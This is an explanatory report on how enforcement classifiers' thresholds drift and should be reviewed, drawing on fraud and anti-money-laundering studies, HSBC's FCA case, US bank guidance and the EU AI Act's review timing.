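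When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the odds roughly halve, so a payment that scored 0.091 should now score 0.047. The bank can correct all its scores this way and keep the threshold at 0.091, or keep the old scores and raise the threshold to 0.167. Either way, it blocks the same payments.

Neither remedy makes the classifier better at telling frauds from honest payments. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines tools for predicting violence by people awaiting trial, explains that rescaling scores without changing their order does not change the available trade-offs between the two errors. If new kinds of fraud have made the ranking worse, the bank needs to retrain the model.

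Refitting the scores seems the better default. It keeps the value judgment (the 0.091) separate from the estimate of how common fraud is. It also corrects every threshold at once, which matters if the bank has a review band or different thresholds for large and small payments. The drawback is that a refit is easy to overlook, because the written policy still gives a threshold of 0.091 even though the number of blocked payments may have changed a great deal. If an organisation requires approval to move a threshold but lets engineers refit scores freely, engineers can still change who gets flagged without approval.

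Drift causes extra trouble for organisations that choose thresholds by a general accuracy measure instead of a cost ratio. One popular measure is *F1*, which combines precision and recall but includes no judgment about costs. In simulations reported in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), the threshold with the best F1 rose sharply as violations became rarer, over a range of more than 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

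### How much new data a refit needs

Changing one number takes far less data than rebuilding a model. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) built a risk score from a 2015 survey of American school students and applied it to four later surveys. The score ranked students almost equally well each time, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four.

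They then tried to repair the model with limited new data. The simplest repair shifted every score by the same amount on a log-odds scale, the same kind of correction as the base-rate formula. With 1,000 new answers, this shift brought the scores close to calibration in 76% to 88% of trials, and with 2,000 it did so in at least 92%. Refitting the whole model on 250 answers made it worse at ranking students, and the simple shift beat refitting in all 50 comparisons.

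About one student in ten reported a suicide attempt, so 1,000 answers contained roughly 100 positive cases. At a base rate of 1%, a bank would need about 10,000 randomly chosen payments to find 100 frauds. It can save some of that effort because, as Flores and colleagues point out, a single threshold needs calibrated scores only near the threshold, so a score of 0.7 doesn't have to mean a 70% chance of fraud if the threshold is far from 0.7.

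Small samples can still help when the base rate has moved a lot. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell when they had watched enough of a video to answer a question, and used eight labelled videos to reset only the threshold. This closed 93% of the accuracy gap between the old threshold and the best possible one when the base rate had shifted, but reduced accuracy when it hadn't. Even the best threshold was at most three percentage points more accurate than always answering "not ready", so the recovered accuracy was less useful than 93% suggests. The harm in the stable cases is still a good reason to check for a shift before revising the threshold.

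### Evidence from Bitcoin transactions

In *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, Bhatt and Sharma (2026) tried to measure the losses caused by outdated thresholds in the search for money laundering. They used 46,564 Bitcoin transactions from 49 time periods, each labelled as licit or illicit. The illicit share fell from 14.3% in the first ten periods to 5.3% in the last nine.

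For each period, the study trained a simple statistical model on the previous ten periods. It chose the threshold that would have given the lowest error total over those ten periods and applied it to the new one. The total counted each missed illicit transaction as 10 false positives, and as 25 in a second run. The benchmark was the threshold that would have given the lowest total in the new period itself, which nobody could have known in advance.

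| Cost ratio | Mean loss, threshold from past data | Mean loss, threshold from hindsight | Past data relative to hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 202 | 134 | 1.51 |
| 25 | 360 | 205 | 1.75 |

Bhatt and Sharma used a new model and a new threshold in every period, so their comparison shows how far a constantly revised threshold falls short of hindsight. They present this shortfall as the loss from fixed thresholds, but it is little evidence of the effect of leaving one alone for years. In one test closer to that case, they applied a single model and threshold from the first 34 periods to all the rest. They gave no hindsight figure for that test, and the model also ranked transactions much less well in the later periods, so it is impossible to say how much of the loss came from the threshold.

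The hindsight benchmark also exaggerates what revision could gain. It picks its threshold using the same transactions it is scored on, so it can never do worse than any other threshold. The last nine periods averaged about 530 transactions each, about 28 of them illicit. With so few illicit transactions, the best threshold in hindsight depends heavily on how a handful of transactions happened to score. At a cost ratio of 25, the average gap of 154 equals only about six missed transactions per period. Some of that gap would remain even if nothing had drifted. Shuffling the transactions across periods and rerunning the test could show how much.

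Their test of quicker revision is more useful. They kept each model but re-chose its threshold using only the most recent periods.

| Threshold re-chosen on | Change in loss, cost ratio 10 | Change in loss, cost ratio 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 periods | +10% | +23% |
| Last 3 periods | −2% | +3% |
| Last 5 periods | −3% | +6% |
| Last 7 periods | 0% | +3% |

None of these revisions closed the gap, and the one based on the least data did the most harm, as one would expect if the best threshold in a small sample is mostly noise. The test may make revising look slightly worse than it is, because the model appears to have been trained on the recent periods, where its scores would look better than they do on new transactions.

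Unfortunately, the study didn't try refitting the scores. At ratios of 10 and 25, the thresholds it chose averaged 0.198 and 0.085, about twice the 0.091 and 0.038 that the cost formula gives, which suggests that the scores weren't calibrated around the threshold. The base rate doesn't seem to have been the main problem. At a ratio of 10, the average threshold was 0.192 in the third of periods with the lowest illicit share (2.2% on average) and only 0.206 in the third with the highest (22.5%). Frequent retraining had probably already adjusted the scores to the recent base rate.

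When Bhatt and Sharma switched from the simple model to XGBoost, a more powerful method, the loss fell by more than any threshold revision had achieved. At a ratio of 10, it fell from 202 to 114, which is lower than the simple model achieved even with perfect hindsight. At a ratio of 25, it fell from 360 to 274.

The study has other limits. It reports 48 test periods, but training each model on ten periods would leave only 39 of the 49 for testing, so the earliest models presumably learned from fewer than ten. It also assumes that the operator soon learns the truth about every transaction, including those it never flagged. A real exchange would have much less information, so its revisions would probably do worse.

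### When offenders adapt

For decades, US law has required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Some customers avoid the report by splitting a large sum into smaller ones just below the limit, which is called structuring and is itself a federal crime. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, pleaded guilty in 2015 to withdrawing cash this way. The limit is easy to avoid because it is public and fixed, and because it depends only on the transaction amount, which customers control.

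Offenders can't see a classifier's score, which makes it harder to avoid, but they can experiment. A fraudster with hundreds of stolen cards can try different kinds of payment and find out which ones go through. If the threshold stays the same for a year, the fraudster has plenty of time to use what they learned. Moving it slightly doesn't help much, since they can run the same experiment again. Reviewing some randomly chosen cases below the threshold is a better defence, because any case might then be reviewed, however low its score.

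Adaptation by fraudsters is dangerous partly because it can look like success in reducing fraud. Suppose the bank keeps using threshold A and catches half as many frauds as before. There may be half as much fraud, or half of the fraudsters it used to catch may have learned to score below A.

| | Fraud has halved | Fraudsters have adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Honest payments flagged | 1,990 | 1,980 |
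| Precision | 17% | 17% |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 600 |

The bank can't tell from its flags which of these has happened. If fraud has halved, it should raise the threshold to B. If fraudsters have adapted, raising it would let even more of their payments through. The bank should instead lower the threshold if those payments now score just below A, or retrain the model if they have become indistinguishable from honest ones.

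Only testing below the threshold can distinguish the two situations. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged payments would contain about two frauds in the first situation and about twelve in the second. A sudden increase in cases just below the threshold, without a similar rise at lower scores, is another sign that offenders have worked out where it is. Bhatt and Sharma don't model adaptation, so their results don't show how quickly it makes a threshold less effective.

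### How long to wait between reviews

A review costs money, and so does an outdated threshold. Suppose that a review restores the best threshold, and that the excess loss then grows by *a* dollars a month with each month that passes. After *T* months the excess losses add up to about *aT*²/2. If each review costs *K*, the average monthly cost is

$$C(T) = \frac{aT}{2} + \frac{K}{T}$$

The first part rises with longer intervals and the second part falls. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

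$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{a}}$$

For example, a bank might spend $6,000 reviewing 1,000 payments and $2,000 on analysis, so *K* is $8,000. If the excess loss grows by $1,000 a month, the best interval is the square root of 16, or four months.

| Months between reviews | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | $8,500 |
| 2 | $5,000 |
| 3 | $4,167 |
| 4 | $4,000 |
| 6 | $4,333 |
| 12 | $6,667 |

Nobody knows *a* precisely, but a rough estimate is enough because any interval from three to six months costs nearly the same. If the bank's estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the interval it picks will cost only about 6% more than the best one. The bank can estimate *a* by applying last year's threshold to each later month's cases and calculating how much it would have lost.

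The number of known violations sets a separate limit. If a classifier catches 80% of violations, and a review measures this on a random sample containing 50 of them, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

or nearly 6 percentage points. The true recall could easily be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. An organisation that takes eight months to find 50 violations would have only 25 at a four-month review, with a standard error of 8 points. It would mostly be reacting to chance. It should either wait longer or pay for more below-threshold testing, whatever the interval formula gives. The error will be larger still if each unflagged violation in the sample stands for many others.

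### Testing the formula

Research on when to retrain or recalibrate models offers some support for this sketch. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, weigh the cost of retraining against the loss from an older model. They prove that over a horizon of *T* steps, the best number of retrainings is at most

$$T - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{L}}$$

where *α* is the cost of retraining and *L* is the most that one step's difference in training data can change the loss. This contains the same square root of cost over drift, although it limits the number of updates and doesn't set an interval. With the bank's figures the square root is about 2.8, so a system that the bank will replace within 3.8 months isn't worth reviewing at all.

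In *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, Katz (2026) argues that a model should ideally be updated when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the cost of updating. This rule produces a regular schedule only if evidence against the current model builds up at a constant rate, from the same starting point after each update. In tests on 47,982 monthly data series, choosing a new type of forecasting model every eight months instead of every month increased the error by only 0.06% and used a sixth of the computing time. This fits the flat cost curve. However, the tests used ordinary monthly data, and nobody was trying to evade the forecasts.

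The assumption of steady growth is the weakest part. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, Liu (2026) trained models on five days of online advertising data and measured their calibration over the next four days. The error didn't grow steadily with time for any model. For the most stable model, it rose on the second day and then fell to its lowest level on the fourth. Nine days of advertising data can't show what happens to a bank's threshold over a year, but the result is a reason to measure *a* over several periods before relying on it.

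Excess loss may also grow slowly at first, because a small error near the best threshold adds little loss. Under steady drift, the excess could then grow with the square of time. If the monthly excess is *ct*² after *t* months, the best interval is the cube root of 3*K*/(2*c*). With *K* still at $8,000 and *c* set so that the excess after four months is the same $4,000 a month, this gives 3.6 months instead of four. The best interval depends less on the exact shape of the curve than on its rough size.

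More seriously, a review doesn't always restore the best threshold. When Liu refitted scores using the latest six hours of data, calibration got worse in about a third of cases. With twelve hours of data, the share fell to about a tenth, but it rose again with twenty-four. The amount of data wasn't the main reason, because a sample spread over the twelve hours, but no larger than a single hour's data, did nearly as well as all the data from those hours. A bank that reviews its threshold should therefore spread its sample over the whole period since the last review, including weekends and paydays, rather than just taking the latest thousand payments.

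More frequent refits can also make a system's performance less stable. Rahman and Tabassum (2026) studied 1.35 million loans over nine years in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*. Recalibrating the model every year reduced its average calibration error from 3.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but its performance varied more from year to year than it did without recalibration. An organisation that cares about equal treatment over time might reasonably accept a slightly higher average error to avoid this variation.

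### Calendar or triggers

Reviews can happen on a fixed schedule or in response to an event. The evidence for event-triggered reviews is mixed, although they seem more efficient because they should save effort in quiet times and allow a quick response to trouble.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared fixed and revised thresholds in 3,933 computer experiments, each with a limited number of retrainings. The results below are average accuracy after the data began to change, for simulated data and a model that doesn't learn between retrainings.

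| When the model is retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| When errors pass a set limit | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| When a statistical test detects change | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never | 49% | 50% | 53% |

Scheduled retraining clearly outperformed triggered retraining when the data changed suddenly or gradually. Triggers did slightly better when the data switched back and forth, but that difference could have been chance. The error trigger typically used up two-thirds or more of its retrainings on random noise before any real change had happened. The statistical test, by contrast, often missed gradual change.

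These results may even overstate how well triggers work, because the experiments assume that the operator learns immediately whether each decision was right. Rare violations are another problem for triggers. When Dasari tried the statistical test on card payments, 3.5% of which were fraudulent, false alarms used up all the retrainings in 51 of 54 settings. A false alarm is less harmful, though, if the organisation can still carry out another review later.

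Good timing can still help. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compared triggered updates with the same number of evenly spaced ones, and found that frequency alone couldn't explain the differences in accuracy. In medicine, one research team monitored a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure and updated it only when tests showed a need. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* reports that the model needed one retraining and two recalibrations in six years, and that the updated version was better calibrated than the original. Rahman and Tabassum also found that one retraining and two recalibrations were enough for their nine years of loans. But they chose the trigger levels using the same nine years, so a lender working in real time would probably have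 done worse.

Katz provides the most useful finding for thresholds, from a test of triggers combined with a maximum time between updates. When an alarm caused an immediate switch to the model that had done best on recent data, the trigger did no better than a schedule at short range. When the alarm only prompted the normal selection procedure, using all the available data, the trigger beat a comparable schedule at every forecasting range. The improvements were small, but the same approach makes sense for enforcement. A trigger should open a review that gathers enough evidence to choose the new threshold.

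### A mixed rule

A sensible policy combines a regular review with a few triggers that can bring it forward. The regular review catches slow changes that no trigger detects, and the triggers deal with sudden ones. For the bank, using threshold A with a cost ratio of 10, the triggers could be:

| What the bank watches | Normal level | Open a review if |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, from at least 400 checked flags | 29% | It falls below 20% |
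| Frauds in a random 2,000 unflagged payments | About 4 | There are 10 or more |
| Share of frauds just below the threshold | Under 9% | It is clearly above 9% |
| Flags per 100,000 payments | 2,780 | The number moves by more than 20% |

The 20% limit for precision comes from the point where A and B cost the same. When 0.6% of payments are fraudulent, A's precision is about 19%. The limit for unflagged payments would give a false alarm in fewer than one in a hundred samples and detect the adapted fraudsters in the earlier example nearly four times in five.

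The number of flags is a poor guide to the base rate. If fraud halves, flags fall by only 14%, because most flagged payments are honest. A sudden jump in flags is more likely to come from a software update that changed the scores, or from a broken data feed, than from a rise in fraud.

A bank with calibrated scores could keep a running total of the difference between the predicted and actual numbers of frauds, and open a review when the total gets too large. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) tested a chart of this kind on an image classifier. The total climbed quickly for the classifier's raw scores, which were poorly calibrated, and stayed low after the researchers recalibrated them.

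The organisation should run a test without waiting for any of these numbers when there is a change such as a new version of the model, a much longer watchlist, different cameras, or a change in the law on who pays for a missed fraud. It knows about most of these changes in advance, so it can run the test before they take effect.

The policy also needs a minimum period between changes. After moving a threshold, the bank should normally wait until it has found enough violations, perhaps 50, to measure the result. Otherwise it may reverse a good decision because of two weeks of poor results. In the British police case, a minimum period would have left time to check how many of the lost leads were correct. The policy should allow exceptions for emergencies, such as a faulty update that blocks thousands of honest customers.

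Limiting the size of each threshold change reduces the damage from a mistake. The limit should apply to the effect of the change rather than to the score. With Cognitec's software, for example, moving the threshold by 0.05 would greatly change the number of wrong matches at some points on the scale and barely change it at others.

The bank might instead limit each change to raising or lowering the number of flags by at most 25%. Moving from A to B cuts flags by 75%, so it would then take five changes, and with four months between them the last would come 16 months after the first. That is too long if the evidence for B is strong, so the bank could allow a bigger step after a larger test and approval from someone more senior.

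A trial run can reduce the need for small steps. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control system for hospital software in which cutoffs can move only within ranges declared in advance. If staff override the system too often, it tries out a new cutoff without acting on the results, and clinicians must review the trial before the cutoff takes effect. The system has not yet been tested in live care. A bank could similarly run threshold B alongside A for a month and check a sample of the payments they would treat differently, before the change affects any customer.

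## What bank supervisors require

Some supervisors require banks to review the thresholds they use to screen for money laundering. New York has required continuing analysis of them since 2017, and in 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined HSBC £63.9 million, partly for not testing its thresholds. In 2026 US federal agencies started to leave more decisions about these reviews to the banks.

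### Why banks have the longest record

Thresholds in bank monitoring have probably been regulated for longer than any others because banks have a legal duty to look for suspicious activity and report it. A bank that misses a violation may therefore be breaking the law itself, whereas a police force can fail to spot a wanted face in a crowd without breaching any rule. According to FinCEN (2026), Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 and in 1992 let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes, including an independent audit. It made the programmes compulsory in 2001.

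Large banks also had to automate early. HSBC's two main British systems checked about 285 million transactions a month, far too many for people to read. Supervisors and prosecutors can demand a bank's internal records, so the public knows much more about how banks chose their thresholds than about how police forces did.

Supervisors have mostly worried about missed crimes. An alert usually comes after the payment has gone through, so an innocent customer may never notice it, but some customers lose their accounts. They have trouble correcting a mistake because the law forbids a bank to reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report. According to Morrison Foerster, US regulators clarified in September 2026 that a bank may still tell a customer that a closure or delay may relate to suspected fraud, and may ask where the money came from.

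### New York's Part 504

Part 504 of the New York banking regulator's rules is unusual because it mentions thresholds. It covers state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, cheque cashers and money transmitters. Each institution must have one programme to look for suspicious transactions after they happen, and another to stop payments that US sanctions prohibit. The sanctions programme compares names, so it may need a similarity threshold much like the ones in face recognition.

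The final text, as published by the legal database Justia, requires an institution to:

- analyse continually whether its scenarios and "threshold values" are still relevant (a scenario is an automated rule that looks for one kind of unusual activity)
- test the whole monitoring programme before and after launch
- document its current thresholds and the assumptions behind them
- control, report and audit any changes
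- provide enough money and qualified people to run the programme

By 15 April each year, the board or one or more senior officers must also confirm to the regulator that the programme complies. The institution must keep the supporting records for five years.

Part 504 doesn't set a threshold or require a cost ratio. It requires thresholds "designed to detect" possible crime, and a very low threshold would serve that aim best. It also doesn't specify how often "ongoing" analysis must happen, which makes it hard to prove that a bank is late. The yearly statement partly makes up for this by giving someone senior a deadline for asking whether the work has been done. But the people who sign may rely on reports from staff and outside vendors, and they confirm compliance only to the best of their knowledge, so a director could sign in good faith without ever seeing a threshold.

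### The ban that New York dropped

The first version of Part 504 would have banned the kind of alert caps that U.S. Bank used, though the rule would not have applied to U.S. Bank, which has a federal charter. A marked-up copy of the New York Department of Financial Services' *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* shows what changed before the department issued the final rule in 2016.

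| | Proposed rule | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the programme because staff can't review all the alerts | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Known weaknesses | Not mentioned | The institution must document them and its planned repairs |
| Testing | Before and after launch, and periodically | Before and after launch |
| Updating the monitoring programme | No stated interval | At "risk-based intervals" |
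| Who certifies | Chief compliance officer or equivalent | Board or senior officers |
| False certification | Explicit warning of criminal penalties | No explicit warning |

The move to the board or senior officers is arguably an improvement, because they control the budget and a compliance officer often doesn't. Most of the other changes weakened the rule.

The ban had serious faults, though. It depended on a bank's motive, and a bank that raised a threshold could nearly always say it was removing useless alerts. It also applied only to changes, so a bank worried about being stuck with too many alerts would have had a reason to set its thresholds high from the start.

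A strict reading could have discouraged good revisions. HSBC later retuned its thresholds partly because its reviewers couldn't keep up, and the new settings flagged customers that the old ones had missed. A better rule would have let banks make such changes but required them to estimate how many more violations they would miss. The final rule requires adequate funding, which still gives the regulator some grounds to object if a bank raises a threshold only because it is short of staff.

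### HSBC's unused yearly review

From September 2010, HSBC's guide to CAMP, the bank's main monitoring system, required a review of thresholds at least once a year, and monthly in some situations. A regulator might want a written rule like this, but the FCA's *Decision Notice* (2021) describes HSBC's failure to follow it.

| Year | What internal or outside reviewers found |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Staff didn't understand how the thresholds worked and seldom updated them |
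| 2011 | CAMP had over 2.8 million threshold settings, almost impossible to test |
| 2014 | The bank had no defined process for tuning thresholds and no instructions for setting them |
| 2016 | More than three-quarters of thresholds had not changed since 2012 or earlier |

HSBC could not have followed the yearly rule, because reviewing 2.8 million thresholds in a year would mean checking about 11,000 every working day. The bank divided its customers into groups with similar habits and gave the groups their own thresholds. This is sensible in principle, but somebody has to maintain every added threshold. By February 2011, 7% of the customer groups had no thresholds.

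In 2011, the reviewers recommended drastically cutting the number of settings. HSBC started reviewing all its thresholds at the end of 2012, but found that it first had to fix problems with the system's design and data.

In August 2016 HSBC introduced 15 new scenarios. It had no past alerts from them, so it used a statistical method to set about 16,000 thresholds in a week. The bank expected more alerts and took on about 650 people to help review them, but an outside monitor still found the volume unsustainable.

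HSBC had planned to tune the new thresholds after seven months, using the alerts they produced. It delayed this work to get the new scenarios running sooner, which was reasonable for a few months. But the retuned thresholds were still not in use in March 2018, 19 months after the launch.

### Too many alerts and too many misses

Some of the new thresholds were far too high. One scenario was meant to detect changes in a customer's behaviour, but for 5.4 million retail customers it produced an alert only if activity rose to about 5,000 times its yearly peak. In another, a group of customers who typically spent £19,322 a month would have had to spend over £153 million to trigger an alert. HSBC later rated these thresholds a low-risk issue. That rating might be defensible if other scenarios covered the same customers, but the FCA notice quotes a description of the result as "effectively non-coverage".

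Other scenarios produced far more alerts than staff could handle. One was meant to find large transactions, but its alerts could include payments as small as £25. Nearly 35% of its alerts took more than 90 days to review.

HSBC's own figures suggest that the thresholds greatly limited what the new scenarios could find. Before the launch, HSBC checked the scenarios against just over 17,000 suspicious activity reports from the previous year. The scenarios covered the kinds of activity in 88% of these reports, but with the thresholds set, they would have picked up only about 10% of the reports. Any bank can run this test with little extra work, because it already has the reports. The test can't reveal crimes that the bank has never noticed, so it doesn't replace sampling below the threshold.

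When HSBC finally retuned the thresholds, it estimated that average monthly alerts would fall 48%, from 319,127 to 164,736. Once the new thresholds were in use, about 13% of the retail and commercial customers flagged would not have been flagged under the old ones.

A bank with thousands of thresholds can sometimes reduce both useless alerts and missed suspicious cases by raising the thresholds that are too low and lowering those that are too high. Suppose only 1% of the cases just above one threshold are suspicious, while 20% of those just below another are. Raising the first threshold enough to remove 1,000 alerts would miss about 10 suspicious cases. Lowering the second enough to add 500 alerts would catch about 100. Overall, the bank would review 500 fewer alerts and find about 90 more suspicious cases.

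Under the cost formula, if all missed violations are equally bad and all false positives are equally bad, every threshold should flag cases above the same probability of a violation. A bank can therefore keep raising some thresholds and lowering others until borderline cases are about equally suspicious everywhere. After that, catching more violations again means accepting more false positives.

There is stronger evidence that HSBC's old thresholds produced useless alerts than that they missed crimes. The number of customers flagged stayed about the same after the retuning, so many of the alerts that disappeared were probably repeat alerts about the same people. If 13% of the flagged customers were new, a similar number had presumably dropped off the list. The notice doesn't include how many customers in either group turned out to be suspicious. HSBC had tested only cases that produced alerts,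 so it could not rule out that the retuned thresholds were also missing suspicious activity.

The notice uses "false positive" only for alerts caused by technical faults, and calls a valid alert that doesn't justify a report "unproductive". A bank using those definitions could report very few false positives even if most of its alerts were unproductive.

### Alerts that nobody saw

Until August 2016, HSBC also had suppression rules, which automatically discarded alerts that the bank thought unlikely to matter. By 2015 they were discarding 67% of the alerts that CAMP produced in Britain. A suppression rule is in effect a second threshold. A bank could thoroughly review the threshold for producing alerts without noticing that nobody saw most of the alerts it produced.

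In 2011 HSBC discovered that one rule had been suppressing every alert on retail accounts in Wales. The bank could not work out why anyone had created the rule. When staff reviewed the 89,000 suppressed alerts, they filed 1,780 suspicious activity reports, one for every 50 alerts.

Another customer, who ran a construction company, declared an income of £40,000 a year. In June 2011 he paid in £128,000, including £88,000 in cash. The rules suppressed the alert, along with four others that year, and he later pleaded guilty to VAT fraud.

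Most of the suppressed alerts were probably unimportant. HSBC later reviewed 100,000 of the 4.4 million alerts it had suppressed between 2008 and 2016, and filed only 68 reports. But the Welsh rule was far worse than that average, and a bank can find such a rule only by testing each rule separately.

The sample included every suppressed alert on a high-risk customer, yet 63 of the 68 reports concerned customers whom HSBC had rated medium or low risk. A bank can therefore miss a good deal of crime if it largely stops looking at low-risk customers. HSBC had far more low-risk customers than high-risk ones, so the figures don't show that a typical low-risk customer was as suspicious as a high-risk one.

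HSBC did not dispute the findings, and its early settlement reduced the fine by 30%. The FCA also acknowledged that the bank had invested heavily in fixing the problems and made real improvements.

### The 2026 change in US guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the OCC, which is U.S. Bank's main regulator) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of bad outcomes from decisions based on models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they also withdrew a 2021 statement on how the old guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

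The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is voluntary, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of the law or an unsafe practice, so they could still punish a bank that behaved as U.S. Bank did. But an examiner who found that a bank had stopped testing a model would have less basis to object before the neglect caused serious harm.

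The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The 2011 version had no such size limit, according to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026). The new text also leaves out several kinds of software:

| System | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A classifier that scores payments for laundering risk | Yes |
| A fixed rule with no statistical basis, such as an alert for cash deposits above a set amount | No |
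| Generative AI, for example a program that drafts a summary of an alert | No |
| Agentic AI, for example a program that investigates and closes alerts by itself | No |

Leaving AI agents that close alerts out of the guidance seems odd, because such an agent could do the same job as HSBC's suppression rules, and a fault in it could hide suspicious customers just as effectively. The regulators say these systems are new and changing quickly, and that banks should apply their own controls to them. They also plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, so further guidance may follow.

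The guidance says that how often a bank monitors a model should depend on the type of model, the availability of new data or methods, and the model's importance to the bank. It doesn't set an interval. Models that help a bank meet legal requirements generally count as riskier, so a bank that follows the guidance would probably monitor its money-laundering classifier more closely than most of its other models.

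Under the guidance, a bank would normally validate a model before using it, but in an emergency it could use the model before validation if it added safeguards, such as limits on the model's use. The bank would then compare the model's predictions with what happened, and consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model if performance moved outside a range the bank had chosen. Such a range is similar to a trigger that brings a review forward. The guidance doesn't mention checking cases below the threshold.

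The OCC had already started to relax its expectations. In 2025 it told community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners had thought it did.

### FinCEN's proposal

FinCEN's proposed rule from April 2026 would also give bank examiners less power to overrule a bank's judgment about where to direct its effort. According to FinCEN's summary, federal bank regulators would have to consult the agency before taking certain kinds of action, and could take some actions against a properly established programme only over the most serious deficiencies.

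It is unclear what would happen to a bank that left one scenario unreviewed for two years, because an examiner might suspect a serious problem but have no evidence until somebody tested the scenario. The proposal still requires independent testing, according to DLA Piper (2026).

FinCEN wants banks to spend less time on compliance formalities and give the police better information about serious crime. HSBC's retuning is some evidence that this is possible, since the bank halved its alerts while flagging new customers. But the change took years of pressure from outside reviewers.

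FinCEN's rule was still a proposal in late October 2026. By then, the Federal Reserve had proposed matching changes for the banks it supervises, as the other federal bank regulators did in April. According to the consultancy K2 Integrity, FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after the final version, so it is unlikely to apply to banks before late 2027.

### Should banks choose their own interval?

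The best interval depends on how fast a threshold goes out of date, which a bank should know better than a regulator. A legal minimum can also become normal practice. In the earlier example, where the best interval was four months, a bank that reviewed its threshold only once a year would pay about two-thirds more. Revising thresholds too often can also do harm, as the Bitcoin study found when it used only the last two periods of data.

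Reviewing every threshold every year can be very expensive. If each review cost $8,000, as in the same example, checking all 16,000 of HSBC's new thresholds would cost $128 million a year.

The main argument against letting a bank choose its own review interval is that the bank saves money by waiting. HSBC ignored its own timetable despite repeated warnings. U.S. Bank stopped its below-threshold tests in 2012, a year after the stricter guidance came out. Looser guidance is unlikely to make a bank like that more careful. If a bank never commits to an interval, an examiner also can't show that a review is overdue.

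A reasonable compromise would let each bank choose its own review intervals and explain them in writing, with a maximum of one year for the thresholds that affect the most customers or the most serious crimes. In the example, an unnecessary yearly review of one such threshold would waste at most $8,000, while the losses from an outdated threshold could keep growing. The bank could test a sample of the less important thresholds and remove any it doesn't need.

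Supervisors would also have to hold the bank to its timetable. The FCA did something like this when it relied heavily on HSBC's own guide to find that the bank had failed to manage compliance with its policies. But enforcing only what a bank has promised gives it a reason to promise less. If HSBC's guide had called for reviews "when appropriate", the FCA would have found it harder to make its case. So supervisors must also be able to reject a review interval that is too long. That could become more difficult in the United States if FinCEN's proposal takes effect.

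## What AI laws and rules for public bodies require

Unlike New York's bank rule, most laws on AI and automated decisions don't mention thresholds. They require somebody to review a whole system, and let that person decide whether to review the score at which it flags people. The most detailed requirements, in the EU's AI Act, don't take effect until December 2027.

### Four ways to time a review

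Laws time these reviews in four ways:

- at a fixed interval, as when the First Step Act requires the US Attorney General to revalidate the federal prison risk tool every year
- after a material change, as when EU law requires a new assessment of a system that someone has substantially modified
- continuously, with no set interval, as when EU law requires organisations to monitor a high-risk system while they use it
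- in advance, by assessing a planned range of changes so that the operator can later move within it freely

Reviews at fixed intervals can detect slow drift, though perhaps many months late. Reviews triggered by a change to the system miss it. Continuous monitoring should detect both drift and deliberate changes, but like New York's "ongoing" analysis, it has no deadline. Assessing a range of thresholds in advance allows quick revisions, but it protects people only if the range is narrow enough to exclude some thresholds.

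### What the AI Act covers, and when

The AI Act keeps its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists most of those used in enforcement, including face recognition in crowds and many systems for policing, border control and public benefits.

Much automated enforcement falls outside Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The annex exempts the detection of financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring and doesn't mention content moderation. Recital 59, one of the Act's explanatory notes, separates the administrative work of tax authorities from law enforcement. A bank choosing between thresholds A and B for card payments would therefore probably have no duties under the high-risk rules, while a benefits agency making the same choice probably would.

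Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, adding a human reviewer doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because human involvement can't change the system's purpose.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. Under the amended Article 113, they apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still writing the rest.

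Under Article 111(2), the rules will apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after those dates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Moving a threshold does not seem to be a change of design, so a private company could keep an old system, revise its threshold every month and never have to comply.

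### Continuous duties under the AI Act

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A police force that builds its own software is both provider and deployer. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows what each must do.

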